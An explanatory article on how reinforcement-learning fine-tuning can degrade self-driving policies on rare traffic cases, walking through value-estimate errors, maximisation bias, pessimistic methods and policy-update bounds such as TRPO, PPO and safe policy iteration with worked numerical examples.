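# Why reinforcement learning can make a self-driving policy worse on rare cases

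## Driving policies, reinforcement learning, and what counts as getting worse

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use it for self-driving cars because nobody can write down the right manoeuvre for every traffic situation, but scoring a drive afterwards is much easier. Training produces a policy, the rule that maps what the car observes to what it does. A policy can consist of hand-written rules, but in much current research it is a neural network. Developers usually train the network to imitate recorded driving first, then refine it using reinforcement learning or other methods, as the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes.

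Reinforcement learning fine-tuning therefore starts with a policy that can already drive, and it can make that policy worse. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) lists policy drift as a known difficulty of the method, and says the policy sometimes ends up performing worse than the imitation policy it came from. According to *OPTED* (2026), nobody has yet demonstrated this kind of fine-tuning for end-to-end models (networks that go from raw sensor data to a driving path) at the scale that superhuman driving would require.

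### One left turn

In an unprotected left turn, a car crosses traffic that no light is holding back. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, simulated one at a T-junction in the driving simulator CARLA. Other vehicles approach from two directions with randomised driving styles, and the car has to find a gap and turn through it.

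The state is the policy's input, which here is the location, speed and heading of the car and of each vehicle around it. An action is a choice the policy can make. Ten times a second, it picks one of seven candidate paths covering the next six seconds, or a path that brings the car to a stop. The reward is 1 when the car completes the turn and 0 otherwise, including when it collides or stands still so long that the simulator counts it as stuck.

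The return is the sum of the rewards over the drive, with later rewards discounted. Zhou and colleagues multiply by 0.995 for every step of delay, so a turn that ends after five seconds (50 steps) has a return of about 0.78 and one that ends after ten seconds about 0.61. A value estimate, or Q-value, is a prediction of the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following a stated policy π afterwards:

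Q_π(s, a) = E_π[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

where γ is the discount factor and E_π the average over the ways the traffic might behave.

Suppose, with invented figures, that pulling out now succeeds 90% of the time and takes five seconds, while waiting for the next gap succeeds 99% of the time and takes ten. After discounting for time, the Q-values are 0.90 × 0.78 ≈ 0.70 and 0.99 × 0.61 ≈ 0.60, so a policy that maximises return pulls out now, even though this is ten times as likely to fail. Now add a penalty of −20 for a collision. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses this weight in its reward function. If every failure is a collision at the moment the turn would have ended, the values become about −0.86 and 0.48, so the policy waits. A policy with a higher return is better only by the standard written into the reward, which a passenger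 may not share.

### From one drive to the next policy

Nobody hands the car its Q-values. It has to estimate them from experience, in a cycle that runs many thousands of times.

The car drives with its current policy, and now and then tries an action other than the one it rates highest, since otherwise the data would never show where the alternatives lead. After each step the software stores four things: the state, the action, the reward and the state that came next. It then draws a batch of stored steps (64 in the left-turn experiment) and adjusts the weights of the value network. In standard deep Q-learning, the method on which Zhou and colleagues build, each adjustment moves Q(s, a) closer to a target:

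r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

that is, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. At the end of a drive there is no next state and the target is simply the final reward. Over many adjustments the information about how drives end spreads back to the decisions that led there. The policy changes along with the estimates, because in each state it takes whichever action now has the highest Q-value. Then the car drives again, makes different choices, and reaches states that the old policy may never have reached.

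Other algorithms keep the policy in a separate network and use value estimates to decide which way to adjust it. The cycle is otherwise much the same, and its basic form has no step that compares the new policy's driving with the old policy's. Hu and colleagues illustrate a possible result, in which a car that drove safely under the old policy hits another vehicle after the algorithm explores and updates the policy.

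### More data and unknown performance

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) write in *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* that training a reinforcement-learning driver on more data does not always improve its performance, and they call this a safety concern. More data may still usually help, but their claim means that no one can assume a given update will. An earlier paper with the same lead author, *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021), had already identified scenarios with few training cases as a likely source of trouble.

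Putting a new policy on the road is risky even if it turns out to be better than the old one, because someone has to make that decision before the evidence is in. The old policy's record of drives and failures doesn't cover the new one, since the updated car acts differently in at least some situations and nobody has yet counted the outcomes there. Suppose there are two candidate policies (newly trained, not yet accepted for use), one of which will prove better than its predecessor and one worse. If their developers know equally little about both, installing either is the same gamble, and pedestrians and other drivers are exposed to the risk without having agreed to it.

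Some methods steer a learning system away from states where its estimates are uncertain, but Zhou and colleagues note that a car on a public road cannot control which situations it encounters.

### Worse than what?

Calling a driving policy "worse" requires a comparison, and studies use at least three. They compare the new policy with the starting policy, which was in use before the training in question began; with the previous version, which the latest update replaced; or with a fixed baseline, often a rule-based planner.

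The answers can differ for the same policy. Suppose a starting policy completes 90% of left turns, training raises this to 96%, and a further update lowers it to 93%, while a rule-based planner used as the baseline completes 85%. The final policy is better than both the starting policy and the baseline, but it has regressed by three percentage points from the version it replaced.

After two epochs (rounds of training) of online reinforcement learning, the driving model in *MindDrive* (2025) had a driving score of 78.04 and successfully completed 55.09% of its test routes. With more epochs, these figures fell to 73.69 and 45.12%. The model clearly regressed from its two-epoch version, but the drop alone does not show whether it ended up worse than the imitation policy it started from. In *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, the drift is a decline relative to the starting policy.

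In the left-turn experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained an ordinary deep Q-learning policy from random weights and compared it with a rule-based planner. The learned policy performed worse than the planner until about 120,000 training steps, then passed it, and levelled off after about 200,000. During the first 120,000 steps, the policy was still catching up with the planner. Reinforcement learning had not made its driving worse, because the network had no earlier skill to lose.

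The left-turn policy is still unsafe at step 50,000 despite this distinction, and the experimenters call it hazardous to use the policy that early. But the distinction matters for deciding what to do next, because more training fixed the left-turn policy and caused the damage in *MindDrive*.

Promises about safety differ in the same way. Cao and colleagues (2023) make two: that further training "always improves or maintains" current performance, and that the system matches or outperforms the car's default driving policy at every stage. The first promises monotonic improvement, meaning that no version performs worse than the one before, while the second only sets a minimum. Hu and colleagues criticize earlier methods that use a rule-based policy as a safety check on these grounds. Such methods can guarantee a lower bound on performance, but a policy can get worse from one update to the next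 and still stay above the bound. The two promises involve the same comparison only when the update replaces the baseline policy itself, as when a developer swaps a rule-based planner for a learned one.

### An average that hides a loss

Even with the comparison fixed, a single overall figure can be misleading. For example, an old and a new policy might each face the same 10,000 encounters, of which 9,990 are common and 10 are rare.

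| Cases | Encounters | Success, old policy | Success, new policy | Change in successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,990 | 97% | 98% | about +100 |
| Rare | 10 | 80% | 40% | −4 |
| All | 10,000 | 96.98% | 97.94% | about +96 |

The overall success rate rises by almost one percentage point, while success in the rare cases halves. Even if the new policy had failed in all ten rare cases, the overall rate would have been 97.90%. Ten encounters in ten thousand can change the overall rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so a developer who watches only that rate has almost no chance of noticing the decline. Whether the new policy is worse overall depends on what the failures are. If the hundred gains are encounters where the car no longer stalls at a junction and the four losses are collisions, most people would reject the new policy.

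*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, defines a negative flip as a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The table has at least four negative flips among the rare encounters, and there could be six, since the new policy may also have solved the two that the old one failed. The rate depends heavily on the denominator. Four flips are 0.04% of all encounters, 40% of the rare ones, and 50% of the rare ones that the old policy handled. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), which studies the same effect in language models, uses the last of these denominators, the cases that the old version got right.

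Adding data does not remove the flips. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) considers a classifier that developers retrain on the old data plus new data. The retrained model is more accurate overall but has a high rate of negative flips. The idea also applies to driving, but traffic varies from run to run, whereas the old and new versions of a classifier can be tested on the same picture. A single success before a driving update and a single failure after it may therefore be due to chance.

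Some direct evidence also comes from driving. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared ways of refining a planner on a public benchmark. Tuning the whole planning component by reinforcement learning improved the overall score only marginally, and the policy began to fail in many cases it had handled before. The paper's own method reduced this forgetting by 41%. The fully tuned policy also reached the top score for avoiding collisions, 0.99, partly by driving so cautiously that it made poor progress. An average score can therefore hide losses on one goal as well as losses in some situations.

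### Rare and difficult cases

Uncommon driving situations are usually called the "long tail". Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, complain with some justification that the term has no clear definition. Here, a rare case means a driving situation with few or no examples in the training data. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases*, similarly describe long-tail cases as those with little or no data.

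No two moments in traffic are identical, so counting how often a situation occurs requires deciding which moments to treat as the same. In the left-turn experiment, Zhou and colleagues divided the range of each state variable into ten intervals and treated states as one case if they fell in the same interval for every variable. By that measure, the network had trained 431 times on one example case, 38 times on another after 150,000 steps, and never on a third. How many cases count as rare depends on the width of the intervals, from all of them with narrow intervals to none with wide ones. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the training count can overstate the amount of data, since the software can replay one recorded moment many times. Replaying a moment adds no information about what other drivers might have done.

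Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6,391,012 miles of real-world driving logs from the robotaxi company Waymo for long-tail scenarios, such as construction zones and animals or furniture on the road. An automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers cut that to roughly 0.03% of the total. But the filter selected challenging situations as well as infrequent ones, and when the team used a language model to score the "rarity" of scenes, they told it to weigh complexity and risk too.

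Rarity and difficulty are separate properties. A sofa on an otherwise empty road is rare but easy to drive around, while a left turn through dense traffic is difficult even if the training data contains thousands of examples. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) distinguish the two for object detection by whether more data would help. An object is rare if the model makes errors because it has seen too few similar examples, so more examples reduce the error. An object is hard if the scene itself is ambiguous, as when another vehicle hides most of the object, and more examples of the same kind do not help.

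Difficulty, unlike a count, may also depend on which policy is driving. *Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula* (2023) calls it an individualised measure with no perfect benchmark, because a scenario that defeats one policy may be routine for another. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022) suggests that some situations are nevertheless hard for most policies. A model trained to predict which scenarios are hard for one set of planners also picked out useful training scenarios for a different planner, and training more on those scenarios reduced that planner's collisions by 15%.

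Researchers often use difficulty as a proxy for rarity. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), a study of imitation combined with reinforcement learning, measures a scenario's rarity by its predicted difficulty, which is the chance that an existing planner would have a collision or near miss in it. It uses this proxy because a direct measure of how far a scenario lies from the training data is hard to build, and challenging scenarios are generally less frequent. That is reasonable as a rule of thumb, but the sofa and the dense left turn are both exceptions. A policy that does better on the scenarios with the highest difficulty scores may still do worse on those where it has almost no data.

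## Wrong value estimates from few examples

Suppose a car has tried one action *n* times in the same situation, and every attempt has ended in success or failure. Leaving discounting aside, the obvious estimate of the action's value is its share of successes. If the action truly succeeds with probability *p*, that share typically misses the truth by about

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For *p* = 70%, the typical error is 26 percentage points after three attempts, 8 points after thirty and 2.6 after three hundred. Halving the error takes four times as many attempts. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) use the same 1/√n rate in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* to prove limits on how well anyone can choose between actions from a fixed set of records.

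In symbols, each Q-learning adjustment moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way to its target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The value estimate for the last step of a drive settles near the average of the recorded outcomes. If there are only a few outcomes, the estimate is as unreliable as the share of successes among them. The training target for every earlier step includes another estimate, which has its own errors.

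### How an error travels backwards

For example, a car waiting at a junction (state A) could edge forward to a spot where a parked van blocks its view (state B), but it has rarely done so. After a few lucky outcomes, the network estimates the value of the best path out of B as 0.90, although the true value is 0.60. The target for edging forward from A is then 0 + 0.995 × 0.90 ≈ 0.90, when it should be about 0.60. If waiting in A is worth 0.75, and long experience has made that estimate accurate, the car now edges forward when it should wait. Replaying the recorded step from A to B another thousand times doesn't help, because the record is accurate and the error is in the estimated value of B.

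Discounting hardly reduces the error, since 0.27 of the original 0.30 remains two seconds (20 steps) before B. A low probability of reaching B reduces it much more. If edging forward led to B only one time in a hundred, the estimate in A would be off by just 0.003. The errors that matter are therefore mostly in states that the policy can steer into, and an overestimate makes it more likely to do so.

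Small errors also add up. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) proves that the error in a policy's predicted return is the discounted sum of the one-step errors (the gaps between each estimate and its expected target) along the drives that the policy would make. An excess of 0.01 at each of the 50 steps of a left turn adds about 0.44 to the predicted return after discounting, on a scale where the best possible return is 1. The old data may barely cover the states that a new policy would visit on these drives.

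Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, isolated this accumulation in a simple task called a "combination lock". In each of a long row of states, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. As the lock grew longer, ordinary Q-learning deteriorated faster than a version whose targets spanned 64 steps, which passes estimates backwards far less often. The data covered the lock evenly, so scarcity did not cause this difference. Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, explain a drawback of longer targets, which is that they include the rewards from whatever the recorded driver did next, so a good first action followed by a blunder looks like a bad action.

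### Five barely tested alternatives

Errors in value estimates do the most damage when a policy uses the estimates to choose between actions. In a rare case, for example, a car might have six possible actions. The baseline action succeeds 90% of the time, and its estimate is nearly exact because so many drives have used it. The other five each succeed 70% of the time, but the car has tried each only three times.

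Each alternative has a 0.7³ = 0.343 chance of succeeding in all three trials. The chance that at least one of the five does so is 1 − (1 − 0.343)⁵, or about 88%. A policy that takes the action with the highest estimate then replaces an action that succeeds 90% of the time with one that succeeds 70% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of trials, counting an alternative as the winner only if it succeeds in more than 90% of its trials.

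| Trials of each alternative | Typical error of its estimate | Chance that one displaces the baseline action | Average true success rate of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 points | 99.8% | 70% |
| 3 | 26 points | 88% | 72% |
| 10 | 14 points | 13% | 87% |
| 30 | 8 points | 1% | 90% |

If the starting policy used the baseline action, learning from three trials per alternative lowers its success rate in this case from 90% to 72% on average. The number of alternatives also matters. With one instead of five, three trials would mislead the policy only 34% of the time.

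### Maximisation bias

Over many repetitions of the three trials, each of the five estimates would average 70%, the correct value. The highest of the five would average 96%, because the highest estimate tends to be the luckiest. This upward error is called maximisation bias, and the "max" in the Q-learning target builds it into training.

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, cite a formula for its size that Thrun and Schwartz published in 1993. If all *m* actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates are spread evenly between −ε and +ε, the target is too high by up to

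γ · ε · (m − 1) / (m + 1)

The left-turn policy has eight actions, so errors of up to 0.1 would raise its targets by up to 0.077. Van Hasselt and his co-authors also prove that errors can cause overestimation without being random. If m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates sum to zero, the highest estimate still exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the mean squared error.

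An overestimate is harmless if it is the same for every action, because the ranking doesn't change. But errors tend to be largest where data is scarcest, so the actions with the least evidence are the most likely to be ranked highest. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this a spurious correlation between uncertainty and value. Van Hasselt and colleagues found extreme overestimates in two Atari video games, and the scores in both dropped during training when the overestimation began.

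### Actions that nobody took

A neural network that estimates values will give an estimate for any action, including one that nobody has ever taken in that state. If the data contains nothing similar, the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call the unrealistic values that can result extrapolation error. The policy ignores an action if its estimate is too low, but may select it if the estimate is too high.

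Logs of good human driving are especially prone to this problem. Competent drivers don't turn across the path of an oncoming lorry, so the logs have no example of what happens after such a turn. The network has to extrapolate from the turns that drivers did make.

Fujimoto and his co-authors tested a standard algorithm on a simulated hopping robot. In one experiment, two agents used it to learn from the same data, but only one of them chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. When the algorithm was given an expert's data instead, it soon learned to take actions that the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar result on Atari games, where the tested algorithms did worse than the policy that had supplied their data.

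In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained a deep Q-learning agent to drive a truck and trailer on a simulated one-way highway. The agent caused collisions in situations far from its training, and its Q-values came with no indication of their uncertainty.

A policy that keeps collecting data can correct an overestimate, because it tries the overrated action and records the result. With a fixed data set, as Fujimoto and colleagues point out, the error is permanent. But correcting an overestimate on the road requires the action to fail. In the five-alternatives example, an average of 1.7 alternatives start with a perfect record, and each usually has to fail once before its estimate drops below 90%. At a busy junction, these failures might all happen within a day. In a rare case, the next opportunity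 may be months away, and the failure may be a crash. An underestimate is even less likely to be corrected, because the policy stops choosing the action and gathers no evidence in its favour.

### Which errors more driving removes

Zhou and colleagues distinguish two sources of error in a policy's value estimates, scarce data and imperfect fitting of the network. They separate both from the randomness of traffic, such as other drivers' unknown intentions.

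More driving reduces the error from scarce data only if it brings new examples of the rare case. Suppose the case makes up one in a thousand encounters. To try each of the five alternatives 30 times, the car needs 150 examples, which takes about 150,000 encounters even if it tries an alternative every time the case occurs. About 45 of those trials would fail. That many failures would be acceptable in a simulator whose traffic behaves like real traffic, but hardly on a public road.

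A value estimate can happen to be right even without training data. In the left-turn experiment, the networks' estimates for the case that never occurred in training were close to the true value. How well a policy performs in such a case is unknown, and it may not be bad.

Fitting errors can survive any amount of data. van Hasselt and colleagues demonstrated this by fitting curves to exact values, with no noise at all. A stiff curve missed even some of the points it was fitted to. A more flexible one passed through all of them but strayed further from the truth in between, and the errors were larger where the points were far apart. Training also gives each case weight according to how often it appears in the data, so more ordinary driving shrinks the influence of a rare case. (Forgetting, in which training on some cases damages performance on others, is a separate problem.)

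Park and colleagues tested how much more data alone helps, using simulated robot tasks and up to a billion recorded steps, a thousand times the usual amount. None of the four standard methods they tried solved all four tasks, and success rates often levelled off far below 100%. Enlarging the network to 591 million parameters was not enough either. They chose very long and difficult tasks, so a short manoeuvre like a left turn may suffer less from the same problem. Still, the results are strong evidence against assuming that data from a larger fleet will eventually eliminate the errors.

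More driving does not make traffic less random. An action that works 90% of the time still fails one time in ten, even if developers know that rate precisely. Better sensors could remove some of the randomness, because anything the policy cannot observe, such as a hidden cyclist, counts as chance. Randomness is also why small samples are so misleading. If the same action in the same state always had the same result, one trial of each alternative would be enough to compare them.

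### Do double estimators solve the problem?

Van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning in 2010 to counter maximisation bias. The method trains two value estimates on different data, selects an action with one and takes that action's value from the other. This helps because a run of lucky outcomes in one data set is unlikely to recur in the other.

In the five-alternatives example, the highest of the six estimates averages 0.99, and ordinary Q-learning passes this value back to earlier states. Double estimation uses the first three trials of each action to choose an action and a second set of three to estimate its value. That estimate averages 0.72, which is exactly what the policy will achieve, so double estimation limits the damage to earlier states. However, the policy still picks a 70% action in 88% of cases. Basing the choice on all six trials lowers this to 47%, but only because there is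 twice as much data.

Double DQN, the common version of double Q-learning for neural networks, corrects less of the overestimation because its second estimate comes from an older copy of the same network. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. The paper's method, which trains two estimates that share most of one network, reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47. Using two entirely separate networks reduced overestimation further, often to the point of underestimation, but the resulting policies performed worse overall than those trained with the shared network.

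A double estimator also does not supply missing data. Hoel and colleagues tested a highway agent that was a Double DQN, and it still caused collisions in situations outside its training.

### Do pessimistic estimates solve it?

Pessimistic methods lower each estimate by an amount that grows with its uncertainty. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, subtract such a penalty every time they update a value. In a single state, a simple version ranks actions by

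estimated success rate − c / √n

Take c = 0.5 and suppose the baseline action has 900 trials. Its score is 0.90 − 0.017 ≈ 0.88, while an alternative with three successes out of three scores 1 − 0.289 ≈ 0.71. The policy therefore keeps the baseline action, so pessimism solves the five-alternatives example. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) explains more generally that a method that uses its raw estimates may need data about every possible policy, because any of them could be chosen because its value was overestimated. A pessimistic method can do well without such complete data.

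The same penalty also blocks real improvements. An alternative that truly succeeds 98% of the time would also score 0.71 after three successes, and it would need 19 in a row to overtake the baseline action. In a rare case, those 19 trials may never happen. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even when their true value might be high.

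Xiao and colleagues prove that pessimistic, neutral and even optimistic rules have nearly the same worst-case guarantee, and that no rule is best in every problem. Pessimism works well when the data covers at least one good action thoroughly, but a pessimistic rule picks a bad action if the data covers only bad ones. Driving logs probably include good actions in ordinary traffic, since drivers and rule-based planners handle most of it competently. They are least likely to include them in rare cases, where the usual response may be poor or no action may have any record. If no action has a record, every penalty is equally large and the ranking is a guess.

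Fujimoto and colleagues propose a related remedy that restricts the policy to actions resembling those in the data. In their tests, it was the only method that matched or beat the data-collecting policy on every task. They also prove that a basic version never does worse than that policy from any state in the data. However, the proof assumes that an action taken in a given state always has the same result, which is not true of traffic.

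There is some evidence that pessimism helps a policy learn from driving logs. *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025) trained a policy on recorded Waymo driving with Conservative Q-Learning, a pessimistic method, and found it significantly more successful than the best imitation policy trained on the same data. This result doesn't show how well pessimism works in cases that the logs don't contain.

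A policy can also fail by being too cautious. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that some of the learning methods tested avoided collisions by staying behind slow vehicles indefinitely, and their success rate was 0%. The paper attributes this to training getting stuck in a local optimum (a policy that no small change improves), so it is not direct evidence against pessimism. But a heavy penalty on uncertain actions could produce the same behaviour if the logs contain few examples of overtaking, and you could not detect it from a collision count alone.

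## Training steps that lower performance

A reinforcement-learning update can make a policy worse even when every value estimate is exact. The training data comes from the old policy's drives, so the update weights each situation by how often that policy encountered it. The updated policy drives differently, so it encounters different situations.

### The performance difference lemma

The value of a state, V_π(s), is the average return from that state under policy π. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state:

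A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s)

If an action has an advantage of 0.05, taking it once and then following the old policy returns 0.05 more, on average, than following the old policy throughout. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved how these one-off gains add up when the policy changes for good. With J(π) as the expected return over a whole drive, their performance difference lemma is

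J(π′) = J(π) + E_π′[ A_π(s₀, a₀) + γA_π(s₁, a₁) + γ²A_π(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The new policy's return is the old policy's return plus the discounted sum of the advantages along the new policy's drives. This is because each advantage equals, on average, the reward at that step, plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. In the discounted sum, every value after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. That leaves the new policy's return minus the value of the starting state, and that value is the old policy's return.

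The lemma averages the old policy's advantages over the states that the new policy visits. If the new policy's actions have an average advantage of at least zero in every state, it cannot do worse than the old policy. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) points out that estimation errors usually leave some states with a negative average advantage. How much harm these states do depends on how often the new policy visits them, which the old policy's data does not show.

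### A step that looks good on the old drives

This example returns to the junction with the parked van, with new invented figures and no discounting. The old policy waits for a gap 99% of the time, and succeeds in 80% of those attempts. The other 1% of the time, it edges forward to the spot behind the van and creeps out slowly, which succeeds 90% of the time. Its overall success rate is 80.1%. An update then produces a candidate policy that always edges forward but pulls out from behind the van at once, which succeeds only 50% of the time.

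Edging forward has an advantage of 9.9 percentage points (90 − 80.1). Pulling out at once has an advantage of −40 points, but the old policy was behind the van in only one drive in a hundred, so weighting by the old policy's drives gives a predicted gain of 9.9 − 0.4 = 9.5 points. The candidate is behind the van on every drive, so by the lemma its success rate changes by 9.9 − 40 = −30.1 points, from 80.1% to 50%.

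All the estimates in this example were correct. If the algorithm could set each decision separately, the car would still creep out from behind the van, and the success rate would rise to 90%. But a neural network makes both decisions with the same weights. An update that makes the car bolder at the junction may also make it bolder behind the van, which would lower the training objective by only 0.4 points.

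Algorithms work with the predicted gain because they can compute it from data they already have. Schulman and colleagues explain why this often succeeds: if the change in policy is small enough, any step that improves the prediction also improves the real return. Kakade and Langford's method, conservative policy iteration, therefore takes only part of the step. At each decision, the new policy follows the candidate with probability α and the old policy otherwise:

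π_new(a | s) = (1 − α) · π_old(a | s) + α · π_candidate(a | s)

| Share of the candidate (α) | Predicted success | Actual success | Success behind the van |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.1% | 80.1% | 90% |
| 12% | 81.2% | 80.7% | 85% |
| 24% | 82.4% | 80.1% | 80% |
| 40% | 83.9% | 77.6% | 74% |
| 100% | 89.6% | 50.0% | 50% |

Overall return is highest at a share of about 12%, and above 24% it is lower than under the old policy. But even the best step lowers the success rate behind the van from 90% to 85%, so a guarantee that overall return will not fall doesn't rule out a regression in a rare case.

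The worst-case guarantees are weak for long drives. Kakade and Langford cite a standard result that switching a policy completely to the actions with the highest estimated values can lower its return by up to 2γε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error in any state's estimated value. With γ = 0.995, an error of 0.01 allows a loss of 3.98, so the bound gives no protection in the left-turn task, where returns lie between 0 and 1. Their own rule guarantees only a tiny improvement. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values are on the same scale, and the candidate's average advantage on the old policy's states is 0.1, the rule sets α to 1/8,000 and guarantees a gain of 0.00125.

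### A penalty of 16 on a scale of 1

Mixing two policies is awkward when each is a large network, so Schulman and colleagues extended the guarantee to any change of policy:

J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − 4εγα² / (1 − γ)²

Here L is the return predicted from the old policy's states, and ε is now the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. The symbol α now means the largest change in the policy in any state, measured as the share of probability that moves from some actions to others.

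For a discount factor of 0.995, a largest advantage of 1 and a largest policy change of 0.01, the penalty is

4 × 1 × 0.995 × 0.01² / 0.005² ≈ 16

In the left-turn task, the bound then guarantees only that the new policy's return is at least about −15, which is uninformative because no policy there can score below 0. To bring the penalty down to 0.01, the update could move at most 0.025 percentage points of probability in any state. The penalty is large mainly because the drive is long, and a discount factor of 0.99 would cut it from 16 to 4.

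The formula covers the worst case, and most updates do far less damage. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty would make steps very small, so their practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces it with a limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies, which measures how much they differ. Limiting the divergence in every state would require too many constraints, so TRPO limits its average over the states that the old policy visited. Despite these approximations, TRPO tended to improve policies steadily in tests on simulated robots and Atari games.

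A limit on the average KL divergence between the old and new policies hardly restrains changes in rare cases. Suppose a situation makes up one in 10,000 states, and an update changes how often the policy brakes there from 99% of the time to 1%. The KL divergence in that situation is about 4.5, but it adds only 0.00045 to the average, which is less than a twentieth of the limit if the limit is 0.01.

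Later work strengthened the theoretical case for limiting the average change in policy. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derives an improvement bound that penalises the average change instead of the maximum, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves that the worst possible loss from a TRPO step depends on the chosen limit. These results concern the overall return and assume that the true averages are known. *Uncertainty-Aware Policy Optimization* (2020) warns that errors from a small sample can invalidate the argument for steady improvement. Its method tightens the limit when the data is noisy and obtains a bound that holds with a chosen probability, apart from approximation errors.

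### What clipping in PPO does

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a simpler successor to TRPO, has no explicit limit on the KL divergence. For each recorded action, it computes the ratio r between the action's probability under the new policy and under the old one, and maximises the average of

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the estimated advantage, ε is usually about 0.2, and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of it. If the old policy yielded with a probability of 30% and yielding has a positive advantage, the recorded example pushes that probability up to 36%. Beyond that point it contributes nothing. If yielding has a negative advantage, the push stops at 24%.

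The ratio can leave the range despite clipping. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, found ratios above 4 on almost all their benchmark tasks, although the upper end of the range was 1.2. Once an example's ratio has left the range, that example no longer contributes a gradient, but the other examples in the batch still change the shared weights and can move its ratio further out. Across a million samples, the condition for this held in 25% to 45%, depending on the task.

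The ratio also covers only the action the car took. For example, a policy might proceed with a probability of 60%, creep forward with 30% and stop with 10%. If the car proceeded and the new probabilities are 60%, 40% and 0%, the recorded ratio is exactly 1, even though the car now never stops. Wang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence can be infinite even when every recorded ratio stays within the range. Their modified version of PPO, which pushes a policy back once it has moved too far, outperformed ordinary PPO on several benchmarks.

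*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) cites an argument that PPO's clipping limits the change in policy if the gradient steps are the right size. According to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), an update can go arbitrarily far past the clipping range, but PPO still qualifies for a guarantee of steady improvement under mirror learning theory. That guarantee assumes that the advantages are exact and each update is solved fully, whereas a real update takes a few gradient steps on a sample. Clipping is useful in practice for limiting policy changes, but if a rare case is missing from the batch, there is no ratio to clip for it, so clipping does not limit how far the policy can change in that case.

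### Safe policy iteration

Some methods try to allow larger steps while keeping the guarantee. Pirotta and colleagues proposed one of these, safe policy iteration, in 2013, and Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues extended it in *Safe Policy Iteration* (2021). In each round, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed improvement over the current one, and it stops when it finds none that is guaranteed to be better.

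Metelli and colleagues begin by bounding how much a change in policy can alter how often the car visits each state. They measure the change in the policy and the change in state visits by summing the absolute differences in probability, so 0 means no change and 2 means no overlap. The change in state visits is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average change in the policy, or 199 times when γ = 0.995. A policy change of 0.01, which moves half a percentage point of probability from one action to another, could therefore change state visits by up to 1.99. In that worst case, the old data would contain almost nothing about the states the car visits under the new policy.

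Their bound on the improvement is

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ 𝔸 / (1 − γ) − γ · D · S / (2(1 − γ)²)

where 𝔸 is the new policy's average advantage on the old policy's states, D is the average change in the policy, and S is the gap between the states where the new policy's average advantage is highest and lowest. Using an average instead of a maximum makes a large difference when an update changes few states. If a policy changes by one percentage point of probability in only 1% of the states visited, the TRPO penalty is still about 16, but the penalty here is at most about 0.16.

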